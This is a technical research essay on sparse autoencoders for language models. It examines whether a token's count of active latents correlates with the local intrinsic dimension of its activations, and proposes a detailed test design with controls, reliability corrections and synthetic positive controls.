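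That comparison probably makes perplexity look less informative than it is. The trees could split the data into groups of only two excerpts, and with a single predictor, trees that split so finely mostly fit noise. An easier test was to distinguish the fifth of excerpts with the highest dimensions from the fifth with the lowest. In Qwen's middle layer, a forest using perplexity alone, given one excerpt from each group, scored the high-dimensional one higher 85% of the time, compared with 98% for the linguistic features. Perplexity therefore carries information about dimension, but less than the features do.

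The most useful features changed with depth:

- In the early layers, the number of tokens was the best predictor in all three models, and longer excerpts had higher dimensions.
- In the middle layers, excerpts with more common nouns and longer words had lower dimensions. More pronouns went with higher dimensions in Pythia and Qwen, as did more subjects in Qwen and Apertus.
- In the late layers, proper nouns, subjects and sentences built around a verb went with higher dimensions.

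Technical prose therefore tended to have low dimensions, while informal or narrative prose tended to have high ones. In Pythia's middle layer, the estimate was 51 after the title of a chemistry paper in which 48% of the words were nouns, and 187 after a sentence about waiting for a band's new record. Pedashenko and colleagues found a similar order for whole texts, with scientific writing lowest and fiction among the highest.

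Removing the three measures of token frequency hardly affected the predictions. In Pythia's middle layer, the explained variance fell from 50.5% to 50.4%. But these measures summarise the frequencies of all the tokens in an excerpt, while the local dimension is that of the last token, which is nearly always a full stop. The measures therefore cannot show how the local dimension differs between rare and common tokens.

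The neighbourhoods are also large, at 1,000 neighbours each. With only 10 neighbours, the linguistic features explained 17% of the variance in the same layer of Pythia. The features may predict dimension better in larger neighbourhoods because these reduce noise, or because they cover a broad region in which texts of the same style lie together. Domenichelli and colleagues published correlations with perplexity only for 1,000 neighbours, so it is unclear how surprisal relates to dimension closer to the token.

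### From whole texts to single tokens

A correlation between prompts can even reverse between the tokens of a prompt. Suppose two prompts each have two tokens:

| Token | Surprisal | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first | 1 | 9 |
| Prompt A, second | 3 | 7 |
| Prompt B, first | 4 | 12 |
| Prompt B, second | 6 | 10 |

Prompt B has the higher average surprisal and average dimension, but within each prompt the more surprising token has the lower dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues compared only average surprisal. They also estimated dimension from distances between tokens in the same prompt, whereas neighbours in a shared reference set can come from any text.

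Domenichelli and colleagues use a shared reference set, but they pair the dimension at a passage's final full stop with the average surprisal of up to 100 tokens, of which the full stop is only one. Their correlation therefore describes how the dimension at the end of a passage varies with the difficulty of the whole passage. It doesn't show whether the dimension is higher at an unexpected word in the middle of a sentence than at an expected one.

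Excerpt length may also have affected the correlations. Longer excerpts had higher dimensions in the early layers, and they should also have lower average surprisal, because language models usually predict later tokens better. That would lower the correlation between dimension and surprisal in the early layers, where it was close to zero.

### Active counts and surprisal

No published study appears to report the correlation between active count and surprisal across tokens. The closest evidence comes from Dooms and Wilhelm, who found that common n-grams activate fewer latents than rare ones. They fed each n-gram to GPT-2 small directly after the opening marker. With no other context, a single token's surprisal depends mostly on how common the token is, so the rare tokens were also the surprising ones. The result is therefore equally consistent with active count following frequency or surprisal.

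Running text would separate token frequency from surprisal as explanations for the active count. After "San", the fairly rare token "Francisco" has low surprisal, while the very common token "the" would have high surprisal. "Francisco" should therefore activate more latents than "the" if the count rises with token rarity, and fewer if it rises with surprisal.

Dooms and Wilhelm also built autoencoders that add a stored vector for the current token to the reconstruction. These needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction quality. Some of the active latents in an ordinary autoencoder seem to represent which token is present, regardless of context. Comparing surprisal with the active counts of both designs could show how much of any correlation comes from the token's identity, but the paper does not report such counts.

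Activation length could also link surprisal to the active count, since greater length can raise the count in some autoencoders. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, length alone explained 32% of the variance in the next token's surprisal in Llama-3.1-8B, 15% in Gemma-2-2B and 18% in Gemma-2-9B. It explained no more than 6% in the other five models. A few extremely long activations, such as those of opening markers, could account for some of this relationship. The Gemma figures matter most because the Gemma Scope autoencoders preserve differences in length between tokens. Their counts could therefore correlate with surprisal through length alone, even if surprising tokens had no more features than others.

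Reconstruction error does not consistently follow surprisal. In the residual stream, it rises with position in the text, while earlier research that Lieberum and colleagues cite found that the language model's loss, which is its average surprisal, tends to fall.

Stępień and colleagues, who use autoencoders that adapt the active count to the input, conclude that their counts correlate closely with the complexity of a text. Neither they nor Yao and colleagues, who also use such autoencoders, compare the count with surprisal, which they could have computed for every token from the language models they studied.

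### Correlations from word frequency and position

Word frequency alone could make active count, estimated dimension and surprisal correlate, because rare tokens tend to have higher values of all three.

Suppose half the tokens are common and average an active count of 40, a dimension of 8 and a surprisal of 2 nats. The other half are rare and average a count of 60, a dimension of 12 and a surprisal of 8 nats. Within each group, the three quantities vary independently, with standard deviations of 10, 2 and 3. Frequency then accounts for half the variance of each quantity, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, even though a rare token's count does not help predict its dimension or surprisal.

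Position works differently. Dimension rose along the text in the measurements of Lubana and colleagues, and the count may rise too, but surprisal tends to fall. Suppose that, in addition to the effect of frequency, tokens in the second half of a text have counts that are higher by 20, dimensions that are higher by 4 and surprisals that are lower by 6 than tokens in the first half. If rare words are equally common in both halves, the correlations are:

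| Pair | Frequency only | Frequency and position |
|---|---|---|
| Count and dimension | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Count and surprisal | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dimension and surprisal | 0.50 | 0 |

The effects of frequency and position reinforce each other for count and dimension but cancel out for surprisal. The entire correlation between count and dimension would therefore come from frequency and position, though a researcher who saw these numbers might conclude that count and dimension are closely linked and that surprisal is unrelated to both.

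The sizes of these effects are invented, and real effects might not cancel. No one has shown that the active count or the local dimension of single tokens rises with position. But the example shows why controlling for surprisal is not enough. If only frequency had an effect, controlling for surprisal would lower the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.33, because surprisal is an imperfect measure of frequency. If both frequency and position had effects, the correlation would stay at 0.67. In either case, comparing tokens of the same frequency at the same position would bring it to zero.

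## How to test the per-token correlation

A researcher could test the correlation directly by counting the active latents for each of several thousand activations, estimating the local dimension around each one, and comparing the two sets of numbers. Public models and autoencoders are enough for this. The difficult part is choosing tokens and neighbours that make the numbers comparable, and ruling out other reasons for a correlation.

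### Choosing the autoencoders

TopK autoencoders are unsuitable because they fix the number of active latents per token. The original Gemma Scope autoencoders are a good starting point because Lieberum and colleagues trained them with the same penalty per active latent on every token.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer suite for Google's Gemma 3 models that covers a more systematic range of sizes and target counts. Its dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million latents, with target counts of 10, 50 and 150, for four layers in each of five models. However, like the version of JumpReLU with a target count, these autoencoders have a penalty that pushes all tokens towards the same count. A weak correlation might therefore only mean that training had narrowed the range of counts, so these autoencoders are better as a second check.

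Researchers who train their own autoencoders can avoid this problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) adjust the strength of the penalty during training until the average count reaches a target. The penalty per latent is the same for all tokens at any moment, so counts can still differ between tokens.

Testing a second model family would show whether the result is specific to Gemma. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes autoencoders for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and targets of 80 or 160 active latents per token. As of June 2026, release of the weights was planned within months. These autoencoders also have a target count, so anyone using them should first check how much the counts vary between tokens.

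The test should include several dictionary sizes, average counts and layers, because the active count depends on the autoencoder as well as on the activation. But each combination adds another chance of a false positive. Three dictionary sizes, three average counts, three layers, three values of $k$ and two estimators give 162 correlations. Even if all the true correlations were zero, about eight would be significant at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore choose one main combination in advance and use the others to check whether the result generalizes.

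### Choosing tokens and neighbours

In the closest existing design, Domenichelli and colleagues estimated dimension for 2,000 excerpts using a separate reference set of 15,000. They point out that earlier studies used the same items as both evaluated points and neighbours, which made the estimates depend heavily on the chosen evaluation set. The evaluated tokens and the reference tokens should also come from different documents, because otherwise a token's nearest neighbours may be other tokens from the same passage.

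Their excerpts nearly all end in full stops, so the design needs changing for words inside sentences. In a mixed reference set, a common word's neighbours are mostly copies of itself and a rare word's neighbours are mostly other words, as Osman and colleagues found. Two separate reference sets avoid mixing these cases:

- **Same word.** The researcher picks 100 words, collects 2,000 reference activations and 100 evaluated ones for each, and searches for neighbours only among activations of the same word. The estimate then describes how that word varies with context.
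- **Other words.** The reference set contains 15,000 different words, one activation each, and the search skips the evaluated token's own word. The estimate then describes how other words spread around the token, whether the token is rare or common.

The correlation could differ between the two versions, because they measure dimension at different scales. The same-word version is the stricter test, since differences between words cannot produce a correlation within one word, but it leaves out rare words, which have too few occurrences.

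Before searching for neighbours, the researcher should remove duplicate activations, as *Less is More* does, and store the rest at high precision. In that paper, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of RoBERTa's activations raised the estimated dimension by more than one. Rounding errors of a similar size could have a similar effect.

### Estimating dimension and correlating it with the count

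The estimates should cover several values of $k$, such as 20, 50 and 100, and at least two kinds of estimator, such as maximum likelihood and Expected Simplex Skewness. A third option, the Full Correlation Integral, centres the neighbourhood, projects it onto a sphere and fits a curve to the distances between pairs of points. Domenichelli and colleagues discard its estimate when the fit is poor, so a researcher using it should check that the discarded tokens do not have unusual active counts.

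The choice of estimator can change the result. In the middle layer of Pythia, the same linguistic features explained 51% of the variance in dimension estimates from Expected Simplex Skewness, 42% in those from the Full Correlation Integral and 26% in those from maximum likelihood. A weak correlation with one estimator might therefore be due to that estimator.

Spearman's rank correlation suits this comparison because a few extreme estimates have little effect on it and it doesn't require the active count to rise linearly with dimension.

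Tokens from the same document share a topic and style, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tokens. Suppose the sample has 200 documents with 50 tokens each. Within a document, any two tokens' counts have a correlation of 0.3, and so do their dimensions. Even if count and dimension are unrelated, the variance of the measured correlation is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of about

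$$1 + (50-1)\times 0.3\times 0.3 = 5.4$$

The standard error is then about 0.023 instead of 0.010, as if the sample had about 1,850 tokens instead of 10,000. A bootstrap by document accounts for this. The researcher draws 200 documents at random with replacement, recomputes the correlation from all their tokens, and does this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give the uncertainty interval.

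### Controls

Several other variables could make the count and the dimension rise or fall together.

| Variable | Reason to control for it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | Longer activations can push more latents over their thresholds, and short ones can distort distances | Include the length in a partial correlation |
| Position | Dimension rises along a text, and the count may too | Include position, or compare tokens at similar positions |
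| Word identity and frequency | Rare words can have higher counts and different kinds of neighbours | Compare occurrences of the same word |
| Local density | Sparse regions have distant neighbours and gave the autoencoder fewer training examples | Include the distance to the $k$th neighbour |
| Beginning-of-text tokens | Their activations are identical, and some autoencoders never trained on them | Exclude them |
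| Dense latents | They follow position, word type and entropy | Repeat the count without them |
| Surprisal and entropy | Unexpected tokens may raise both quantities | Include the token's own surprisal and the entropy of the next prediction |

The test needs three measures of each token's position: its distance from the start of the text, from the start of the paragraph and from the start of the sentence. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues examined can track any of these, so one measure is not enough.

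The simplest check for dense latents is to leave out every latent that fires on more than a tenth of tokens and count the rest. McDougall and colleagues eliminated dense latents from Gemma Scope 2 by adding a penalty during training. Eliminating these latents doesn't remove the information they represented from the activations, so rarer latents may still represent some of it.

A partial correlation measures how two variables relate after removing what a third can predict about each. If $r_{cd}$ is the correlation between count and dimension, and $r_{cz}$ and $r_{dz}$ are their correlations with a control $z$, it is

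$$r_{cd\cdot z} = \frac{r_{cd}-r_{cz}\,r_{dz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cz}^2)(1-r_{dz}^2)}}$$

Suppose count and dimension have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the rarity of the word. The partial correlation controlling for rarity is $(0.5-0.36)/0.64$, or about 0.22, which is less than half the original correlation.

With several controls, the researcher converts all the variables to ranks and fits two linear regressions that use the controls to predict the count and the dimension. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two regressions' errors. Subtracting each word's average rank first restricts the comparison to occurrences of the same word. If a control has a curved effect, such as one that changes steeply over the first few tokens and little afterwards, dividing the control into bands works better than fitting a straight line.

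### Controls that remove a real effect

Controlling for activation length can also remove the correlation that the test is meant to find. Suppose each activation is the sum of $n$ perpendicular features, where $n$ varies between tokens and each feature's strength varies slightly around 1. The active count and the local dimension both equal $n$, but the squared length of the activation is also about $n$. Among activations of equal length, $n$ therefore hardly varies, and the partial correlation falls to about zero. In this example, length lies on the causal path from the number of features to the measurements. In other data, length could vary for unrelated reasons and inflate the count.

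Local density causes the same difficulty, because the distance to the $k$th neighbour partly measures dimension. Surprisal could also be on the causal path, if an unexpected token adds features that raise both the count and the dimension.

It is best to report three correlations: one without controls, one controlling for word and position, and one also controlling for length, density, surprisal and entropy. If the correlation remains after all these controls, these variables are unlikely to explain it. If it disappears only when the last four are added, it is unclear from the data whether they removed a distortion or a real effect.

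A direct test for the effect of activation norm is to scale all evaluated activations to the same norm, pass them through the autoencoder again and recount the active features. However, an activation with many features then has less strength in each one.

### How noise weakens the correlation

Even a perfect relation between count and dimension would produce a weaker measured correlation, because each dimension estimate is noisy. Let $C$ and $D$ be the true count and dimension, and let $c$ and $\hat d$ be the measured values:

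$$c = C + e_c, \qquad \hat d = D + e_d$$

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they do not change the covariance between count and dimension on average. They do increase the variances, which appear in the denominator of a correlation. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true differences:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{Var}(C)}{\text{Var}(c)}, \qquad R_d = \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(\hat d)}$$

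Substituting these into the definition of a correlation gives

$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_c R_d}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, and the true dimension has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. At $k = 20$, the maximum-likelihood estimate for a token with dimension 10 has a noise variance of $10^2/17$, or about 5.9. The true dimensions have a variance of 4, so the reliability is $4/(4 + 5.9)$, or about 0.40. If the count is exact, the expected measured correlation is $0.6\times\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.38.

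| $k$ | Reliability of the dimension | Correlation with an exact count | Correlation if the count's reliability is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

A spread of 20% may be realistic. With maximum-likelihood estimates in Pythia's middle layer, the linguistic features of Domenichelli and colleagues explained 6% of the variance at $k = 10$, 17% at 100, 25% at 500 and 27% at 2,000. The share of variance explained should be proportional to the reliability of the estimates. Starting from the 27% at 2,000, a spread of 20% would predict 6% at 10, 22% at 100 and 26% at 500, which is close to the actual results at 10 and 500 but too high at 100. Falling noise may not be the only reason for the rise, because larger neighbourhoods also cover a broader region.

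Raising $k$ alone therefore reduces the noise but also enlarges the neighbourhood. Raising $k$ and the size of the reference set in the same proportion reduces the noise while keeping the neighbourhood about the same size. For example, going from $k = 20$ with 2,000 reference activations to $k = 100$ with 10,000 gives the improvement in the table.

### Measuring reliability

The noise formula assumes ideal data, so it is better to measure reliability directly. The researcher draws two reference sets of equal size from different documents and estimates each token's dimension with both. The true dimension is the same each time, while the noise from the sample of neighbours is different. The covariance of the two estimates is therefore the variance of the true dimension, and their correlation equals the reliability:

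$$\text{corr}(\hat d_1, \hat d_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(D)+\text{Var}(e_d)} = R_d$$

If this correlation is 0.40 and the observed correlation between count and dimension is 0.38, the corrected value is $0.38/\sqrt{0.40}$, or 0.60. The uncertainty grows by the same factor, from 0.02 to 0.03. When reliability is very low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. The correction is only approximate for rank correlations.

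The two reference sets should share no activations, because estimates that use some of the same neighbours agree more closely than they should. Estimates from separate sets can also agree because they share a bias, such as overestimating the dimension of rare words. Estimates that are reliable in this sense can therefore still be wrong.

If the question is about one particular autoencoder, the count needs no correction. That autoencoder always produces the same count for the same activation, so the count's reliability is 1. The count also needs a correction if the aim is to learn about the number of features in the activation, because another training run could have produced a different count. Gemma Scope 2 includes autoencoders trained from different random starting points for one combination of dictionary size and target count, and the correlation between their counts estimates the reliability.

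### A positive control with known features

If the test finds no correlation in a language model, the methods may be unable to detect one. A positive control checks for this by applying the same methods to data in which the count and the dimension are known to agree. Such data could be built from *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 known feature directions in a space of 768 coordinates and an average of 34 active features per synthetic activation. Features can be correlated, overlap in direction or depend on one another, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) similarly uses this data to check whether common autoencoder scores rise when the latents match the true features better.

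The first version of the control should be easy. The researcher makes ten groups of 5,000 activations, with 2 active features in the first group, 4 in the second, and so on up to 20. All activations in a group have the same active features, whose strengths vary independently, so the correct count and the local dimension both equal the number of active features. Each activation's nearest neighbours lie in its own group as long as changing which features are active moves the activation farther than varying their strengths does.

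The researcher trains an autoencoder on these data, then calculates the correlation between the active count and the true number of features, and the correlation between the estimated and true dimensions. If these are 0.8 and 0.7 and the errors are independent, the correlation between the count and the estimate should be about 0.56. That is the highest correlation these methods would show on these data, even though the true quantities agree perfectly.

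The standard benchmark is a harder test. The strengths of active features vary, so the local dimension is still roughly the number of active features. But a feature's strength averages between 4 and 5 and usually varies by less than 1, so switching a feature on or off moves an activation much farther than a typical change in strength does. Because so many combinations of features are possible, few neighbours will have exactly the same active features, and the estimator will mostly measure changes between combinations. About a tenth of the features also have strengths with a standard deviation below 0.1, so they add to the count but add very little to a practical estimate of dimension.

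The autoencoder will make mistakes too. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, even the best latents detected the true features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 would mean no false or missed activations. Increasing the average count made the latents miss fewer features but fire wrongly more often. Making the strengths vary more also lowered the F1 scores, because weak features became hard to distinguish from overlap between directions. For the test, greater variation therefore makes the local dimension easier to detect but the count less accurate.

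If the easy version succeeds and the standard benchmark fails, the methods work in principle but may miss a real relation in language models. A simple change to the easy version tests for the opposite error, finding a relation where none exists. Each of the ten groups has 20 active features, but the number that vary in strength rises from 2 in the first group to 20 in the last, in steps of 2. The correct count is then always 20 while the dimension ranges from 2 to 20, so the measured correlation should be close to zero.

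### Negative controls on real activations

An untrained autoencoder shows how much correlation arises without learned features. The researcher gives it random directions and sets its threshold so that its average active count matches the trained autoencoder's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a randomly initialised JumpReLU autoencoder as a baseline when they tested how well a language model could explain what latents respond to. Its scores were much worse than those of trained autoencoders but still clearly above zero.

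An untrained autoencoder's active count is very sensitive to the length of the activation vector. The activation's projections onto random directions follow a nearly normal distribution with a spread proportional to that length. If 50 of 16,384 random latents exceed the threshold for an activation of typical length, about 180 will exceed it for one that is 20% longer. The count will therefore correlate with local dimension if local dimension happens to be higher for longer activations.

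A stricter baseline trains only part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with a random, frozen encoder or decoder came fairly close to fully trained ones. The gap was 3% to 8% when classifiers used five latents to detect concepts. If a partly random autoencoder's active counts correlate with dimension as strongly as a fully trained one's, the correlation does not depend on learning the right features.

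Shuffling the activations tests whether the correlation is an artefact of the calculations. The researcher shuffles each coordinate's values independently across all tokens in the evaluated and reference sets. Each coordinate keeps its original range of values, but the shuffle breaks up the combinations that represented features. The researcher then measures local intrinsic dimension again and recounts the active features with the original autoencoder. Any remaining correlation cannot come from the original features, although a few coordinates with very large values could still produce one through their effect on vector length.

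A second shuffle leaves the activations intact and swaps dimension estimates between tokens with the same word and a similar position. This breaks the link between a token's own active count and its dimension but keeps any correlation that comes from word and position. If the correlation drops only from 0.40 to 0.35, word and position account for most of it.

### Which results would settle the question

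| Conclusion | Pattern of results |
|---|---|
| The count tracks dimension | The correlation is positive among occurrences of the same word at similar positions, in most dictionaries and layers and with both kinds of estimator. It is clearly higher than for untrained and partly random autoencoders, and survives the remaining controls |
| Confounding explains the correlation | The correlation is positive without controls but disappears when word and position are held fixed, or an untrained autoencoder produces one just as strong |
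| The count does not track dimension | The correlation is close to zero with a narrow interval, although the dimension estimates are reliable and both versions of the positive control succeed |
| Undecided | Reliability is low, a positive control fails, the estimators disagree, or the correlation disappears only after controlling for length, density, surprisal or entropy |

The researcher needs to define "close to zero" before the test begins. Suppose they decide that a true correlation below 0.2 would be too weak to matter. At a reliability of 0.40, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.13. If the observed correlation were 0.02 with a standard error of 0.023, the 95% interval would be about −0.03 to 0.07, which rules out 0.13. With a standard error of 0.07, the interval would be about −0.12 to 0.16, which includes 0.13, so the result would be inconclusive.

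## What a mismatch would say about the active count as a measure of complexity

If the active count were only weakly related to local dimension, it could still measure complexity in another sense. The complexity of an activation can mean the number of concepts in it, the number of directions in which nearby activations vary, or the number of bits needed to describe it. Researchers usually interpret the active count as the number of concepts, whereas local dimension is the number of directions.

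### Concepts, directions and bits

One concept can vary in several directions. *Projecting Assumptions* cites evidence that language models represent truth along a single direction, but safety-related concepts along several, including refusal, hypothetical stories and role-playing. Conversely, even many concepts add no directions if their strengths are the same in all nearby activations.

The dimension of a set of activations also doesn't determine how many bits it takes to record one of them. Suppose the activations near one token lie along a line 8 units long, and those near another lie along a line 256 units long. Both lines have one dimension, but recording a position to the nearest unit takes 3 bits on the short line and 8 on the long one. If the activations were instead a million isolated points, they would have dimension zero, but identifying one would take about 20 bits.

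*Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023) compares intrinsic dimension with the number of bits a language model needs to encode a text, and notes that no one had shown that the two are mathematically equivalent. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) compares local intrinsic dimension with an information-based measure in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Both measures fell during training, but the dimension followed no consistent order from layer to layer.

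The number of active latents can fall while the number of bits rises. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to transmit activations. If the dictionary has $D$ latents and each active latent's value takes $B$ bits, the description of one activation takes at most about

$$\|a\|_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender must say which latents are active as well as how strongly. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an average of 65 active and 7 bits per value, that is about 1,405 bits per token. Now imagine a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would ever be active, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.) The count falls from 65 to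 1, and the description gets over 40% longer.

### Four readings of a weak correlation

A weak correlation could have several causes, and each predicts something else that a researcher could check.

| Reading | Further result it predicts |
|---|---|
| The count mainly reflects the autoencoder's training | Autoencoders with other random starting points or settings rank the same tokens differently |
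| The dimension estimates are unreliable | Estimates from separate reference sets disagree, and the correlation rises as the noise falls |
| Both are sound but measure different things | Both are repeatable, and they disagree most on tokens whose active latents barely vary nearby |
| They are related only at some scale or layer | The correlation appears at the same $k$ and layer in new texts and other models |

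If the active count and the local intrinsic dimension measure different things, counting only the active latents whose values vary among a token's neighbours should bring the count closer to the dimension. If this reduced count correlates no better with the dimension than the full count does, latents that stay constant among neighbours are not the main cause of the mismatch.

More than one explanation of a mismatch can be true at once. For example, the active counts from two training runs might have a correlation of only 0.3. Then, even if the true number of features matched the dimension perfectly and the dimension estimates were exact, the observed correlation between active count and dimension would be about $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55.

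Individual latents often depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B autoencoders with about 131,000 latents that differed only in their random initialization shared just 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Some latents in each run almost never reappeared in others, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space from run to run. The runs apparently divided that region along different directions.

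Such a difference can change the active count without changing the intrinsic dimension. Suppose one run learns two directions in a plane, at 0° and 90°, and another learns directions at −45° and 45°. An activation at 0° needs one latent in the first run and two in the second. An activation at 45° needs two in the first and one in the second, so the two runs rank these activations in opposite orders by active count.

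Counts may still agree better between runs than individual latents do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappeared in nearly every run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never reappeared, so each reproducible latent adds more to the average count. Neither study reports whether per-token counts agree between runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues fixed K at 64 in their main experiment.

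### When the average count is wrong

The average active count a researcher chooses affects what the latents represent as well as how many fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain this with two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1 when present. Suppose 40% of activations contain only the first feature, 40% contain both and 20% contain neither, but only one latent can fire at a time. If each latent matches one feature, the autoencoder misses a feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If one latent instead points between the features, in a mix of 0.6 to 0.4, the error falls to 0.154.

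They prove a more general result for a simplified TopK autoencoder with features at right angles. If some activations contain more features than the autoencoder can use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Training would therefore move away from the correct latents even if it started with them.

In their synthetic data with an average of 11 features per input, an autoencoder with an average active count of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an average of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct. Autoencoders that started with an average count of 20 and moved down to 11 during training learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and moved up never fully learned them.

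No one knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured mixing indirectly for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using the overlap between latents' directions, which increases when many latents contain a bit of the same feature. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents and found that the overlap rose sharply when the average active count fell much below 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect concepts also performed best at around 200. Most public autoencoders they surveyed average fewer than 100 active latents.

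The figure of 200 is approximate. In one Gemma layer, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of higher counts, so it is more useful for detecting an average that is too low than for finding the best one. The analysis also assumes that each feature is a single direction. There may be no average that suits every latent. At an average of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

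These results matter for the correlation because a mixed latent does not represent a single concept, so counting mixed latents does not give the number of concepts. If the active count correlated weakly with dimension at an average of 50 active latents and more strongly near 200, the autoencoder's training would be a likely cause of the mismatch. Another possible cause would be that the lower count leaves more of the activations' variation in the reconstruction error.

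### Dictionary size

The right average active count also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for 50 synthetic features, the best average was about 7.6 instead of 11, because a dictionary that small can represent only some of the features.

A larger dictionary can represent the same activation with fewer active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and would activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and would activate only the one for blue squares, so the active count would fall from two to one for the same activation.

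They found signs of such combinations in GPT-2. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first, which had 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what the latents represent did not split up this way.

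Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that smaller ones miss, which raises the count. When Leask and colleagues added these new latents to a smaller autoencoder, the average count rose. When they then swapped the remaining latents for their counterparts from the larger one, it fell. The two effects nearly cancelled in their GPT-2 autoencoders, all trained with the same sparsity penalty:

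| Latents in the dictionary | Average active count | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Individual tokens' counts can change even when the average is stable. A token with a rare concept may gain a latent in the larger dictionary while a token with a common combination of concepts loses one, which can change how tokens rank by active count. Correlating the token counts across these autoencoders would show how often this happens.

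A lower count does not always mean a simpler description either. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two ways to represent features A and B, each present or absent. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, using one latent for each feature gives an average count of 1 and a description of 2 bits. Using three latents instead, for A alone, B alone and both together, lowers the average count to 0.75 but lengthens the description to 2.43 bits when each latent is encoded separately. If A and B nearly always occur together, the three latents give the shorter description. For images of handwritten digits, the description was shortest at an intermediate count, where the latents resembled pen strokes. At lower counts, the latents looked more like whole digits.

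### Latents that fire and latents that matter

Many latents may fire without much effect on the model's output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It counted the latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000, and those whose estimated effect on the model's output exceeded a fixed threshold.

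| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Causally active latents | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

These are totals over all inputs, not counts for a single token. Sarkar and Deka chose autoencoders with similar average counts per token. About the same number of latents fired on each token, but 15.6 times as many fired somewhere in the texts. *ELROND* (2026) shows the same difference in autoencoders trained on gradients from an image generator. With K fixed at 32, making the dictionary 32 times wider raised the number of latents used at least once from 1,497 to 9,228.

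The 4.35-fold growth depends on the threshold, which Sarkar and Deka set so that 2% of the smallest dictionary's latents would pass. At a tenth of that threshold, the number of causally active latents grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number that fired, and the result failed the robustness test they had specified in advance. At 0.3 times the original threshold, the causally active count grew 12.3-fold, although the paper's appendix reports growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds from 0.25 to 4 times the original.

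Rarer firing could also explain part of the gap. A latent's score is its average effect over inputs, so if two latents have the same effect when they fire, the one that fires less often gets a lower score. When the average number of active latents per input is fixed, latents in a wider dictionary fire less often on average.

The study therefore doesn't show that most active latents on a token are unimportant. A researcher could test this by switching off each active latent on a token in turn and counting how often the model's output changes noticeably. Like the active count, local dimension doesn't measure importance, because activations can vary in directions that hardly affect the output.

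### Why a strong correlation would not be enough

A count could match the local dimension exactly even if none of the latents stood for a single concept. Suppose activations are sums of two features,

$$x = m_1 f_1 + m_2 f_2, \qquad 1 < m_1, m_2 < 2$$

and the autoencoder has latents along $3f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 + 3f_2$. Both latents are always active, and together they reconstruct every activation exactly. The count and the dimension are both two, although each latent is a mixture. Local dimension depends on the region that the activations fill, and many sets of directions can cover the same region.

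A strong correlation between the active count and local intrinsic dimension would support the count as a measure of directions, unless word frequency, position or vector length explained it. To support the count as a measure of concepts, researchers would also need evidence that the latents match the concepts the model uses.

The correct number of active latents also depends on what the autoencoder assumes a concept to be. Bhalla and colleagues note that some autoencoders treat concepts as directions and add them up, while others treat concepts as points and take weighted averages of them. Those that use points, such as SpaDE, need one more active latent than the others to cover the same flat region.

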